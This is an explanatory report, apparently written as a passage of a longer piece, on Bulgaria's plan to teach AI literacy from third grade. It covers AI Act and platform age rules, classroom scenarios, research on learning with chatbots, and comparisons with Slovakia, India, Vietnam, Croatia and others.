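The literacy duty is less clear. Article 4 originally required any organisation using AI, including schools, to take measures to give its staff sufficient AI literacy, but it did not prescribe a course or certificate. In its November 2025 amendment, the Commission proposed replacing this with a softer rule, under which governments and the Commission would encourage organisations to train their staff. Principals should check the current text of the Act before relying on either version. For high-risk uses, a school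 will need trained people to oversee the system whatever Article 4 requires.

### A teacher shows a chatbot on the board

A teacher is allowed to sign in with an adult's account and type questions that the children suggest, which is the easiest way to let third-graders see a chatbot at work. This meets OpenAI's condition for children under 13, is not an independent conversation in UNESCO's sense, and is not on the AI Act's high-risk list.

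The teacher has to do the typing. OpenAI's terms forbid users to make their account available to anyone else, so calling a child up to type a question would break the terms, even with the whole class watching.

A prompt can easily include a child's personal data. If the class asks for a story about Maria from 3B, who is afraid of dogs, the teacher should change the name and leave out the class before typing the request. OpenAI may use what people enter in individual accounts to improve its services, but they can opt out of having it used for training. Opting out before the lesson takes a minute, but inventing a name protects the child better.

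OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT may produce output that isn't suitable for every age. The teacher can test the questions beforehand, but the answers may differ in class. A screenshot of a good answer is safer for a first lesson and works without internet, although the children can't ask their own questions.

### A third-grader types into one

Nine-year-olds aren't allowed to use ChatGPT in class. Gemini may be allowed on a school account if Google confirms that nine-year-olds are covered, the administrator turns the service on, and the school has a proper contract. Another company's tool could also qualify if its terms allow children that young.

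Supervision is the practical weakness. In a forty-minute lesson with 25 pupils at separate computers, a teacher can give each pupil about a minute and a half. Each child would therefore use the chatbot unsupervised for most of the lesson, whatever the school calls the arrangement.

The added protections help only partly. Google automatically checks the answer the first time a young user asks a factual question, but after that the pupil has to click a button to check an answer. A child who hasn't yet learned why answers need checking is unlikely to click it. Google also advises parents to remind children not to type in their address, school or family information, and not to treat Gemini as a friend or tell it secrets. This advice is sensible, but many nine-year-olds would forget it during an interesting chat.

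A school that wants pupils to type could reduce the risk by using accounts without real names and having pupils work in small groups with an adult at each screen. It could also choose a tool with a narrower task. For example, Google Classroom offers under-18s ready-made opening questions tied to an assignment, which keep the conversation closer to the lesson than an empty chat box does.

Under the AI Act, a chatbot that only answers questions would not be high-risk here. It could become high-risk if it also assessed the child's level and chose the next exercises to match.

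### Software proposes a grade

Suppose a program reads a fourth-grader's composition and proposes a 4 on Bulgaria's scale from 2 to 6, and the teacher may change the mark before entering it. The program is still on the Act's high-risk list because it evaluates learning outcomes. The teacher's final say is one of the safeguards the Act requires.

From 2 December 2027 the supplier will have to manage the system's risks, test it and document how it works. The school will have to follow the supplier's instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, and tell the people affected that it uses the system. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make some older systems comply, so some grading tools on sale in 2028 may not yet comply.

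Even with the delay, a teacher can't grade pupils with an individual ChatGPT account. OpenAI's terms forbid using output about a person for decisions that could materially affect them, and give educational decisions as an example. That probably includes a term mark. The rule wouldn't cover asking ChatGPT to draft marking criteria, because the output isn't about a particular child.

A spreadsheet that compares division answers with a key isn't AI, because it follows fixed instructions, so the Act doesn't cover it. The ministry's guidelines describe learning platforms that give pupils extra exercises and can also suggest grades to the teacher. The school would have to check each function of such a platform separately, and it could switch off the grading while keeping the exercises.

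The harder problem is that teachers may accept a proposed mark because they are tired or in a hurry. To guard against this, the teacher can write down a mark before seeing the program's, then reread the composition if the two differ. This loses some of the time saving that makes the software attractive.

### Software predicts who will fall behind

In its 2024 guidelines, the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science said one benefit of AI was that software could identify pupils at risk of dropping out in time for the school to help them. The AI Act doesn't name such predictions, but it would cover a system that evaluated what pupils had learned and steered their lessons accordingly, or one whose predictions the school used to place pupils in groups.

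A gradebook that alerts the teacher whenever a child misses ten days follows a fixed rule and is probably not AI in the Act's sense. A model might instead combine marks, absences and test answers, estimate that a third-grader has a 70 percent chance of failing mathematics, and assign easier exercises. This is profiling, and it also steers the child's learning, so a supplier would find it very hard to keep the model off the high-risk list.

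The GDPR already applies to both versions. The school or ministry must have a lawful reason to reuse gradebook data for predictions, and for the second version it would almost certainly have to assess the risks to pupils before starting. The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by software when they significantly affect someone, and according to its preamble, such decisions should not be made about children. If a system inferred that a child might have dyslexia, the result could count as health data, which has stronger protection.

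Even a lawful prediction that a child will struggle can harm the child. If the model gives the child easier exercises for months, the child will fall further behind the class, and the prediction will appear to have been correct. A teacher should therefore be able to see why the system raised an alert, overrule the alert, and remove it after speaking to the child. No school should build or buy such a system on its own, because few have anyone who could judge whether it works.

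### What Delcheva's requests would mean for third grade

Delcheva asked for certified tools and further rules, and listed protecting pupils' data among the reform's risks. Her published summary doesn't separate these requests by grade, but the four cases suggest what the ministry would need to settle for the youngest pupils.

"Certified" is hard to define here because the AI Act's formal checks will apply to high-risk systems, and no EU certificate shows that a general chatbot suits nine-year-olds. The ministry would have to write its own criteria and pay someone to test products against them. It could start with a shorter list for grades three and four only, with each entry stating who may type, for what purpose and with what data.

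| What the entry would cover | Illustrative entry for ChatGPT, grades three and four |
|---|---|
| Who types | The teacher only |
| Permitted uses | Demonstrations in class and preparing materials |
| Grading | Not permitted |
| Pupils' data | No names, photographs, marks or health information |
| Next review | Before the start of each school year |

The list would also need to separate study aids from automated grading. One product may both explain long division and mark students' answers, but only the marking is on the AI Act's high-risk list. If the ministry approved the product as a whole, a school could easily take that as permission to grade with it.

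Data rules for teachers could fit on one page. The ministry currently advises protecting personal information by anonymising and masking it, which is correct but abstract. A teacher needs to know that replacing "Maria" with "a pupil" is not enough if the next sentence mentions her wheelchair and she is the only child in the village school who uses one.

By early December 2026 the ministry had not visibly acted on these requests. No list of certified tools has been found, nor any binding rules on pupils' age, their data or automated grading.

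## What does research say about teaching young children about AI and with it?

A few small studies suggest that children aged about 8 to 11 can learn how AI works, and much of that teaching needs no chatbot. Most of the evidence on learning with AI comes from teenagers and university students. The results range from clear gains to worse exam marks, depending largely on whether the AI explains the work or does it for the student.

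### What the new international framework expects of beginners

On 18 June 2026 the OECD and the European Commission presented a framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. It has 19 competences in four domains, according to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*. In these domains, pupils learn to engage with AI critically, create with it, manage it (decide which work to give it) and shape it (understand and improve how people design it).

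The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) gives each competence a basic, an intermediate and an advanced expectation, with a classroom activity for each. It doesn't tie these levels to ages or grades. A nine-year-old would start at the basic level, as would a fourteen-year-old who had never had a lesson on AI. Bulgaria would have to decide how much of the basic level to teach in grades three and four.

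These are some of the basic expectations most relevant to the Bulgarian plan. The last column is an interpretation.

| What pupils should know or do | Sample activity | What the class needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a non-human tool that works from patterns in data | Find what is misleading in phrases such as "AI thinks" | A board |
| AI output needs checking | Compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the teacher's method | A printed solution |
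| AI can use data about a person to make recommendations | Recommend films to a character from a book, then compare this with how AI does it | A book the class knows |
| Data used to train AI can be biased | List facts about a person, such as height, and discuss what they leave out | Paper |
| Some systems follow rules and others learn from data | Direct a classmate who plays a rubbish-sorting robot | Pictures of rubbish |
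| AI can generate an image, story or model | Generate a picture on a theme such as winter and explain how the prompt shaped it | An image generator |

Only one of the 19 basic activities, the one with the image generator, clearly requires pupils to operate an AI tool. Several others use pictures, music or text made with AI, which a teacher can prepare beforehand. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a launch post with the same title as the framework, describes offline and low-tech activities as part of the framework's design. She adds that pupils should learn when not to use AI.

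The framework could help the ministry write the new standard, though nobody is obliged to use it. It includes beginner-level versions of the fact-checking, bias and ethics skills that Ombudsman Velislava Delcheva named. At that level, learners mostly "know", "recognise" or "identify" things. If the ministry used similar verbs for the end of fourth grade, schools could teach nearly all of the material using paper materials.

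But those verbs are hard to assess. A child can recite that AI may be biased without being able to spot an example. Some of the basic activities also look too difficult for third grade, such as reading a model card (a document that describes an AI system's training data, intended uses and limits).

ZUOV, the Serbian state institute for improving education, stresses that the framework extends AI literacy beyond computing lessons. In its summary, ZUOV suggests teaching pupils to evaluate sources in language lessons and covering data and probability in mathematics. This fits the Bulgarian idea of adding AI to existing subjects, but it doesn't solve the problem of a full timetable.

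The Commission links the framework to a media and AI literacy test planned for PISA 2029, the OECD's study of 15-year-olds. The pupils who will take that test are already about 13, so the ministry also has no reason to rush third-grade lessons for the sake of international rankings.

### How to teach machine learning without a computer

In machine learning, software works out a rule from examples, so no programmer has to write it. The framework's rubbish-sorting activity teaches this by having one child play the robot. The version below follows the framework's order of steps, but the details are illustrative.

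1. The class considers what would happen if the robot sorted at random. Most of the rubbish would end up in the wrong bin.
2. The children give the robot a rule: "If you can see through it, put it with the plastic."
3. The teacher holds up a picture of a glass jar. The robot puts it with the plastic, because that is what the rule says.
4. The children look at twenty pictures that people have already sorted, and search for patterns that would give the robot a better rule.

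People write the rule in the second step, and in the fourth they find one in the examples. The teacher can then ask what would happen if every glass object among the twenty pictures were a green bottle. The robot might still get the clear jar wrong, so the children see that the choice of examples matters. The children need no account and enter no personal data.

Another option is to teach decision trees, which sort things through a series of questions, such as "Does it have wings?" followed by "Can it fly?" *Unplugged Decision Trees for AI Classification in Primary Education* (2026) describes how Croatian fifth-graders, aged 10 and 11, used them to learn about image classification without computers. A Bulgarian teacher could have the class build a tree for animals from a science lesson and then test it on a penguin, which has wings but can't fly.

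*Foundational AI Literacy in Primary Education* (2025) describes a longer course for 31 Italian fifth-graders, with four two-hour modules taught mostly without computers. The study had no control group, so it is better evidence that such a course is practical than that it works. It also reports that children who have trouble with sets, tables and tree diagrams struggle to engage with AI concepts. Ordinary mathematics lessons may therefore be the best preparation, and a third-grade teacher could have pupils practise sorting and using tables for some weeks before mentioning AI.

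### What third-graders learned in Türkiye

The study closest to the Bulgarian plan comes from a primary school in neighbouring Türkiye. In *When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed*, Erbaş and Topçubaşı (2026) followed 93 third-graders in four classes. Two classes (46 pupils) had eight weeks of lessons with LEGO kits in spring 2026. The other two (47 pupils) continued their normal lessons on similar themes, such as traffic safety and recycling.

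In some weeks the children programmed fixed rules, such as switching off a device when the classroom was empty. In others they trained a pose classifier, a program that uses a camera to sort body positions into categories. Teams struck each pose several times, labeled the examples, trained the classifier and tested it on other children. When it failed, the teams looked for the reason and retrained it.

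Before and after the course, all the children answered eight open questions about everyday situations, worth 24 points in total. The average score rose from 8.9 to 18.0 in the LEGO classes and from 7.4 to 8.9 in the control classes. On a separate 23-point test of computational thinking, which covers skills such as using loops and conditions, the LEGO classes improved from 10.6 to 14.2 and the control classes barely changed.

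The children's explanations show their misunderstandings more clearly. In the first week, nearly three quarters of the answers scored zero. Many children thought a device was AI because it moved, had a sensor or worked by itself.

| Early misconception | What many children said later | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Anything automatic is AI | AI learns from examples, while other devices follow a rule written in advance | Building both kinds of system |
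| The AI recognises plastic | It recognises a pose that children have linked to plastic | A recycling game played with body poses |
| A wrong result means the device is broken | The training examples may not include people like this user | Testing it on other children |
| More examples are always the answer | Varied examples matter more | Retraining with different people, distances and angles |
| AI is the best choice because it is more advanced | A simple rule is sometimes enough | Defending a choice of technology for a real problem |

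Children playing the recycling game struck a pose to represent each material, and at first some said the AI recognised the waste, although it had only received images of their bodies. This is probably the most useful misconception for a Bulgarian teacher to know about. Adults make a similar mistake when they assume a chatbot knows what happened in their school.

After eight weeks, five of the 46 children still mistakenly judged AI mainly by its appearance. Deciding whether a problem needed AI at all remained the hardest question for the children, although their average score rose from 0.6 to 1.8 out of 3.

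The gain is large, but it probably overstates what an ordinary school would achieve. The researchers wrote a test that closely matched their lessons, and the control classes had no teaching about AI, so we would expect some difference. They compared whole classes in one school without assigning children at random, and they didn't test the children again months later. A pose classifier is also very different from a chatbot, so a child who understands the classifier may still trust a chatbot too much.

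Teacher training is the bigger obstacle for Bulgaria. Topçubaşı, who has taught robotics and AI for more than ten years, gave all the LEGO lessons himself while the class teachers helped. In the BASSCOM survey, primary teachers reported using AI in their teaching the least. Erbaş and Topçubaşı expect ordinary teachers to need training in both the kit and the ideas behind it.

The course also took 14 to 18 hours in total, at 105 to 135 minutes a week. That equals 21 to 27 Bulgarian lessons of forty minutes, or most of a school year at one lesson a week. Adding two lessons on AI to the third-grade syllabus would be unlikely to produce similar results.

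Computer modelling would still be a good starting point. Bulgarian pupils already write fixed rules. To make the comparison that the Turkish lessons relied on, they would also need to train at least one simple classifier. But good programmers won't necessarily understand AI. Among children in the LEGO classes, Erbaş and Topçubaşı found no reliable link between progress in computational thinking and progress in AI literacy.

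Some researchers recommend that curricula describe reasoning a teacher can observe. A learning outcome such as "compares an AI system with a simpler device and explains which one suits the task" would be much easier to assess than "knows what AI is". The ministry could use the first outcome in fourth grade almost unchanged.

### Do children need a chatbot to learn about chatbots?

A randomised study with 145 fifth-graders suggests that children don't need technology to learn most of the basics of AI. *Fostering Elementary Students' AI Literacy in a Learning Environment*, a poster presented in Los Angeles in April 2026, compared a group that worked directly with generative AI for three weeks with a group that used no technology. The AI group improved more at using AI. Its awareness of AI and ability to evaluate it also rose, but not beyond the level of the group without technology. Ethics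 scores were high from the start in both groups and didn't change.

This is fairly direct evidence on whether the standard should ask pupils to use an AI tool or to explain its faults. Practice with a tool seems to teach children to use it. Three weeks is short, and a study of this size could miss a modest difference in evaluation. Still, the ministry would need better evidence to require every fourth-grader to use a chatbot to learn fact-checking.

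Knowing that AI makes mistakes may not be enough once pupils start using it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a two-hour AI literacy workshop in middle school, the years after primary. Pupils then used a chatbot for a science task. The workshop changed how they worked with the chatbot, at least in the short term. Pupils who hadn't attended struggled to choose good prompts and challenge poor answers.

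The study recommends observing what pupils do with AI as well as asking them about it, whereas the BASSCOM survey only asked questions. A Bulgarian seventh-grade assessment could give pupils a chatbot's answer containing a mistake and count how many ask a follow-up question or look for another source. A third-grade teacher could do a simpler version at the board with the whole class.

Children may also misjudge what a chatbot is. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, researchers asked children about a chatbot and a human. The children rated the two about equally able to think for themselves and make decisions, but thought the human much more able to experience things. Older children were no less likely than younger ones to see the chatbot this way, although earlier research on other machines had found that such beliefs fade with age.

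Teachers therefore can't count on nine-year-olds growing out of the idea. The framework's exercise on phrases such as "AI thinks" addresses it directly and takes part of one lesson. Teachers should also be careful with materials that give a chatbot a name, a face and a cheerful personality, because these may make the idea harder to correct.

### What happens when AI does the pupil's work?

Suppose a fourth-grader is stuck on 936 ÷ 4. A chatbot could give the answer, 234, for the child to copy, or it could ask how many fours fit into 9 and leave the child to do the division. The teacher receives the same correct answer either way, so the only way to find out what the child has learned is to set another problem later, without AI.

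Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some of the students, chosen at random, were allowed to use AI. All of them then took a short test without AI, and another test a week later.

Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. The second gain equals 0.21 standard deviations, which would put an average student ahead of about 58 percent of the comparison group. They also wrote better essays unaided a week later.

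The way students used AI, as recorded in their chat logs, may explain this result. Most used it as a tutor, mainly to explain concepts, and their gains lasted. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but that advantage had disappeared a week later. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the main result because only 9 percent of the AI users, perhaps seven people, mostly let AI write, and they chose to work that way. They may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

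An experiment in Turkish high schools had a worse outcome. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied 839 pupils who practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to Contractor and Reyes, the pupils with AI solved more practice problems. In a later exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary version of GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than pupils who had practised without it. A drop of that size would put an average pupil ahead of only about 42 percent of the comparison group.

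Other pupils in the experiment used a version that gave hints designed by teachers and avoided direct solutions. They scored almost the same in the exam as pupils without AI, 0.01 standard deviations lower. The hints appear to have prevented the harm, but doing better in practice didn't lead to better exam results.

Differences in tasks and incentives could explain why the two trials seem to conflict. A maths exercise often has a single answer, so a pupil who gets it from a chatbot has nothing left to do. The undergraduates had to learn a topic for a test, and their payment depended partly on their performance. They also couldn't save time by finishing early, since both groups spent about the same time learning. They therefore had more reason to ask for explanations than a fourteen-year-old with equations to hand in the next day.

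Both trials used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so they are less likely to mislead pupils, but pupils can also copy their answers with less risk of being wrong. There is no obvious reason why more accurate answers would lead pupils to practise more.

The results bear on several parts of the Bulgarian plan:

- **Homework.** Some Bulgarian pupils already let AI do tasks in their place. Teachers who mark only the finished homework will see the benefit of this and miss the cost.
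- **Catch-up lessons.** If an absent child can ask the planned system for the solution, a good self-test result means little. The system should offer a hint first.
- **Approved tools.** The ordinary and the hint-giving versions in the Turkish experiment ran on the same model and had different effects. The list of certified tools that Delcheva suggested would therefore need to name particular settings as well as products.
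- **Results to report.** The ministry could easily count completed exercises and present the total as progress. The Turkish pupils also completed more exercises.

### Can teachers and hints make AI more useful?

Teachers were closely involved in the most encouraging school trial, which De Simone and colleagues (2025) ran for the World Bank in Nigeria. The trial involved 759 secondary students in after-school English classes. Teachers guided the sessions, in which students used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. Contractor and Reyes report gains of 0.24 standard deviations in English and 0.21 on the regular school exam.

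Students got extra English lessons and a teacher's attention along with the chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the chatbot. A Bulgarian school club funded by the ministry's digital project would offer the same combination, so this uncertainty hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal for a pupil using ChatGPT alone at home.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial that compared human tutors with an AI model Google had adapted for teaching. The 165 pupils, from five secondary schools, got help by text chat on Eedi, a mathematics platform. Those supported by the AI solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for those who had only human tutors. The tutors praised the model's questions, which made pupils think further before they got an answer.

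Google and Eedi were testing their own products, and they call the trial exploratory. The comparison was with tutoring by chat, which is different from a teacher sitting beside a child. Still, the trial supports the idea that a good question helps more than a quick solution. If the ministry develops its own Bulgarian model, it could have teachers write hints for the most common mistakes in each topic. This would be slow, but it would give the model hints that a general chatbot lacks.

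AI can also help the adult who teaches, without the pupil using it. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) describes a trial in which an AI system suggested to human tutors what they might say next. Pupils whose tutors had access to it were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of the lesson. For pupils of lower-rated tutors, the gain was as much as 9 points. Tutors with access more often used strategies that build understanding, but some complained that the language of the suggestions didn't suit the pupil's grade.

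This approach suits third grade particularly well because the child needs no account and the teacher can discard a bad suggestion. The size of the benefit is less certain in a Bulgarian classroom. A tutor can immediately use a suggestion with the pupil they are talking to, while a teacher with 25 children would have to read it while keeping order. The system also helped weaker and less experienced tutors most, and many teachers in the BASSCOM survey were highly experienced. These teachers might gain more from saving preparation time than from advice on how to explain division.

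Delcheva's opinion also touches on using AI to give feedback on writing. *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* reports a randomised comparison in which AI feedback helped students' writing as much as a teacher's feedback did but motivated them less. A teacher could let AI draft comments on a composition, then add a sentence about the child's own story, which may encourage a nine-year-old who dislikes writing to write another story.

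The same study tested whether students with better AI literacy benefited more from AI feedback. The results leaned that way but were not statistically significant. The ministry can reasonably hope that lessons about AI will make later lessons with AI more effective, but it can't yet present this as a finding.

### How much of this applies to nine-year-olds?

No comparable trial has been found in which pupils in grades one to five studied mathematics or reading with a chatbot and later took a test without it. The fifth-graders in the randomised study used generative AI, but the researchers measured their AI literacy. The trials in which people learned a school subject from a chatbot involved secondary pupils or adults.

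There is almost no evidence on using AI in normal lessons with children as young as Bulgaria's third-graders, and little even for older pupils. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a study of a platform that tutors 15- and 16-year-olds in Britain for science exams, describes research under ordinary school conditions as still comparatively sparse.

The risk that help replaces effort probably also applies to young children, and it may be greater for them. An undergraduate who lets AI write an essay on carbon capture misses one topic, while a nine-year-old who avoids practising division will need that skill for years in fractions, percentages and later science subjects. Young children are also less likely to notice when they understand an explanation but can't repeat the steps.

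The benefits are harder to transfer to third-graders. A chatbot usually explains things in text, so a child has to read the explanation, work out what is still unclear and type a sensible question. The middle-school pupils who didn't have the workshop found that difficult. Ganka Topalova, the Bulgarian teacher, was worried about the reading comprehension of pupils older than third-graders. With a voice chatbot, children wouldn't have to type, but they would still need to know what to ask.

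Younger children have an advantage in that primary teachers usually watch their pupils' work more closely than secondary teachers do. A third-grader who meets AI only through a teacher at the board has little chance to get it to do the homework. The results from teenagers studying alone would then be a poor guide to the lesson, but still a good warning about what might happen at home once the child has seen how easily AI produces answers.

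The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026), a review of generative AI in education, is cautious. It points out that general-purpose tools were not designed for learning, and recommends that governments support educational tools that researchers have tested rigorously. It also calls for clear expectations on privacy, safety and age-appropriateness. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026*, it also recommends using AI selectively, to enrich mental effort without replacing it.

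This advice is for whole education systems and sets no starting grade. To follow it, Bulgaria would need to ask a supplier for more than a privacy policy before putting its product on an approved list. The ministry could ask how pupils of the same age who had used the product performed on a test they took without it. Few suppliers are likely to have an answer for third grade.

Research on older software may be a better guide to some of the ministry's plans than research on chatbots. Contractor and Reyes cite reviews of earlier school technology that found providing computers and internet access alone had not consistently improved results. Programs that matched exercises to a pupil's level and gave immediate feedback did better, especially in mathematics. The planned catch-up lessons are more like these programs than like an open chat.

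The ministry could also produce some of the missing evidence at modest cost. It could recruit 60 fourth-grade classes and choose 30 at random. Teachers in those 30 would use AI to prepare division worksheets at three levels, so no child would have to use a chatbot. The other 30 classes would use their normal materials for the same number of lessons. A month later, all the children would take the same test on paper, and the ministry would know whether the worksheets help nine- and ten-year-olds learn to divide.

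## Is third grade early compared with other countries?

Third grade is early, but several countries have chosen the same age or a younger one. Slovakia expects pupils to meet its first AI literacy goals by the end of third grade, Vietnam plans AI lessons in every grade, and one of India's national school boards starts in class 3. Croatia starts in fifth grade and makes the lessons optional. These four countries all have a plan for AI in schools, so we can't tell from them what is normal worldwide.

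| Country | Start | Separate or spread out | Compulsory | Hours | Chatbots for the youngest | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria (draft) | Grade 3, age 9 | Spread across subjects | Yes, if adopted | None published | Unclear | Not adopted |
| Slovakia | Grade 1, age 6 | Each school chooses | Yes | None fixed | Yes, with the teacher | In force, phased in by grade |
| India (one national board) | Class 3, age 8 | Linked to maths, science and humanities | Part of the board's curriculum | None given | None in the published activities | Due since April |
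| Vietnam | Grade 1, age 6 | Separate modules, reinforced in other subjects | Yes, for the core | 12 lessons a year in each grade | Schools choose and check tools | Official first year |
| Croatia | Grade 5, age 11 | Separate programme | No | None given | Not specified | Running in some schools, expansion due |

### What Slovakia expects of a third-grader

Slovakia is the closest comparison. Its education ministry approved learning outcomes for AI on 23 February 2026, the same month Bulgaria's ministry presented the Vision. The Slovak ministry's *Dodatok č. 4, ktorým sa upravuje Štátny vzdelávací program pre základné vzdelávanie* (2026), an amendment to the national curriculum that took effect on 1 March, sets these outcomes for the end of grades three, five and nine.

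| Skill | By the end of grade 3 | By the end of grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| How AI learns | Sorts objects by shared features and explains that AI learns patterns in a similar way | Explains how the quality and variety of data affect the results |
| Writing prompts | Words a simple request and enters it together with the teacher | Changes a request to get a better result |
| Checking | Compares simple information from AI with a textbook or children's encyclopedia, with the teacher's help | Guesses the answer before asking AI, then checks facts against trusted sources |
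| Personal data | Knows not to give an AI tool a name, address or photograph | Explains why it is risky to enter personal data |
| AI and people | Explains that AI is not alive and has no feelings or wishes | Notices when AI imitates emotion and keeps a critical distance |

The third-grade outcome on checking is almost the same as the Musala lesson, but with an encyclopedia instead of a map. The outcome on prompts falls between explaining AI and operating it. The child has to word the prompt, but the teacher could type it, which would also satisfy OpenAI's rule for under-13s.

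Slovakia has bought AI tools for teachers. Its education ministry gives those in primary and secondary schools free access to advanced versions of Copilot, ChatGPT, Mistral and Gemini, according to Teraz.sk's *Rezort školstva pripomína riaditeľom aktiváciu účtu pre AI nástroje* (2026). The October headline was about the ministry reminding principals to activate the account, so some schools had probably not done so a month into the school year.

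In Slovakia, even kindergartens have guides meant to prepare children for AI. Teraz.sk's *Rezort zverejnil metodiky pre škôlky, ktoré majú pripraviť deti na AI* (2026) describes their aim as strengthening children's trust in their own experience and in the people close to them, which doesn't require the children to use a chatbot.

### Has Slovak teaching begun?

Slovak schools had to add AI literacy to their own programmes by 31 August 2026, but not for every grade at once. Slovakia is replacing its 2015 curriculum in stages, and the Ministry of Education's *Usmernenie pre základné školy k postupu prípravy a revízie školských vzdelávacích programov* (2026) gives different instructions for the old and new curricula.

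Third-graders still on the old curriculum have AI literacy as a theme across their subjects. Third-graders in schools that switched in 2023 or 2024 are already on the new curriculum, but those schools only had to start with the first year of each stage and can leave grades two and three until August 2027. A third-grader in a school that switched early may therefore wait longer for lessons on AI than one in a school that switched late.

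Schools on the old curriculum may teach the theme within existing subjects, through projects or short courses, or as a separate subject in their optional hours. The ministry sets no minimum number of lessons, so a school could report that it had covered AI whether it spent an afternoon or a term on it.

Teaching materials were also only partly ready. The ministry had published its first ones by the time it announced the change, according to its AI website, ai.iedu.sk. But Rádio RSI English's *New AI Learning Materials to Be Developed for Slovak Schools* reported that in July two universities were still planning new materials for primary pupils.

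Slovakia launched its plan for AI in education in September 2025, with money from the state budget and European funds, according to Eurydice's *Slovakia* (2025). The first classes were due about a year later, in September 2026. No published pilot of the AI outcomes has been found.

Bulgaria's minister seems to be choosing between adding AI quickly to the present curriculum and waiting for a complete overhaul. Slovakia did both. It wrote AI into its new curriculum, which all ordinary primary schools had to start using with first-graders this September, according to Noviny.sk's *Máte doma budúceho prváka?* (2026). The Slovak Ministry of Education's *Dodatok č. 17 k štátnym vzdelávacím programom* (2026) also added a few pages on AI to the old curriculum, for pupils who will finish school before the new one reaches them. Bulgaria could use a similar short addition for this year's third-graders.

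### "From class 3" means something different in India

India's Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) introduced a curriculum in computational thinking and AI for classes 3 to 8 in the 2026–27 school year. The curriculum applies to the board's own schools, but many Indian children attend schools under state boards. The education minister launched it on 1 April, at the start of the academic year, according to the Ministry of Education's *Union Education Minister launches CBSE’s new curriculum* (2026). No later account has been found of how many schools are teaching it.

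The youngest pupils mostly learn computational thinking, or how to think in steps, as a basis for learning AI in higher classes. Teachers use maths games, puzzles and worksheets. A class might break a large problem into smaller ones or read a chart.

Much of India's programme would be familiar to Bulgarian third-graders, who already learn about algorithms and loops in computer modelling. If that programme counts as AI education from third grade, Bulgaria has had something similar for years. The Bulgarian draft goes further by including bias and false information, which are not part of block programming.

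How India assesses pupils may be more useful to Bulgaria than the age at which India starts. Indian teachers assess pupils through written puzzles and group tasks, and also keep a journal of observations on their progress. A Bulgarian teacher could note over a term which children ask, unprompted, where a claim comes from. Such notes would be better evidence of a habit than one test, but marks based on them would be hard to compare between schools.

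### Vietnam sets a number of lessons

Vietnam is the clearest about how much time schools will spend on AI. Its framework provides for 12 lessons a year in each grade from 2026–27, plus optional material for schools that want more, according to VietNamNet. Separate AI modules are meant to ensure that pupils complete the core content. Other subjects reinforce it, and clubs and trips are voluntary.

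Twelve 40-minute lessons a year would give Bulgarian pupils eight hours of AI teaching, or 16 hours over third and fourth grade. That is about as long as the LEGO course in Türkiye that produced large gains. But if third-graders have one computer modelling lesson a week, 12 lessons on AI would take up about a third of that subject's lessons.

Vietnam also requires schools to check that a tool suits the pupils' age and that its terms of use allow it, to supervise pupils, and to have a procedure for reporting incidents. Leaving the hard decisions to each school is a weakness, but schools at least know they are responsible for them.

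Some schools may not have started by the national start date. The Vietnamese ministry told provinces to have schools review their readiness and to give priority to staffing and equipment in mountainous and remote areas. Bulgaria would face a milder version of the same problem in its villages.

### Who starts later, or says no?

Croatia offers "Artificial Intelligence: From Concept to Application" as an extracurricular activity in grades five to eight and as an elective in secondary school. During a pilot in 2024–25, teachers monitored the lessons and helped draft recommendations. Hina's *AI to be introduced as elective subject* reported in February 2026 that the ministry had then begun revising the programme's aims, outcomes, content and teaching methods. The ministry planned to offer the programme in every year of secondary school from autumn, but no confirmation has been found that it did.

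Because the programme is cautious, few children take part. In February it had 5,455 pupils in 240 schools, or about 23 per school, roughly one class. Most of the teachers taught computing, maths or vocational subjects. Lorena Barić, who runs the Croatian AI association CroAI, welcomed the expansion but warned that differences in equipment and support between schools could create an "AI gap". An optional programme makes that gap more likely, because keen schools and keen pupils join first.

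Estonia's AI Leap programme started with much older pupils. In 2025, it gave AI learning tools to pupils in grades ten and eleven, who are about 16 or older. Eurydice reported in November 2026 that the programme was expanding across general and vocational education. Sixteen-year-olds may use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, so Estonia avoided most of the age problems of starting in third grade.

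New York went furthest in the other direction by banning AI entirely in elementary schools, according to Noviny.sk's *Zákaz v New Yorku vs. integrácia na Slovensku* (2026). The article contrasts the ban with the approach in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, which prefer to teach AI literacy and ethical rules. New York isn't a country, but it is an example of a large school system deciding that young children should go without AI. The ban wouldn't necessarily stop teachers from discussing AI using printed materials.

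England is moving more slowly. The government is revising the whole national curriculum and aims to publish the final text by spring 2027, for first teaching in September 2028. In *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*, it promises schools four terms to prepare, whereas Bulgaria's original timetable would have given teachers a few weeks at best.

### What is unusual about Bulgaria's plan?

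Starting in third grade is fairly typical among these countries, as is spreading AI across existing subjects. With AI spread across subjects, though, every teacher may assume someone else is covering it. Vietnam addresses this risk by teaching the core in separate modules and using other subjects for practice. Bulgaria could similarly teach a few fixed lessons in computer modelling, then have pupils check texts in Bulgarian lessons.

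No published pilot measuring pupil outcomes in Bulgaria has been found. The schools that tried the Intel lessons were only testing the materials for teachers. Of the five countries in the table, only Croatia is known to have evaluated its programme before expanding it. Bulgaria could learn little about third grade from the Croatian results, since the pupils were at least about 11 and had volunteered.

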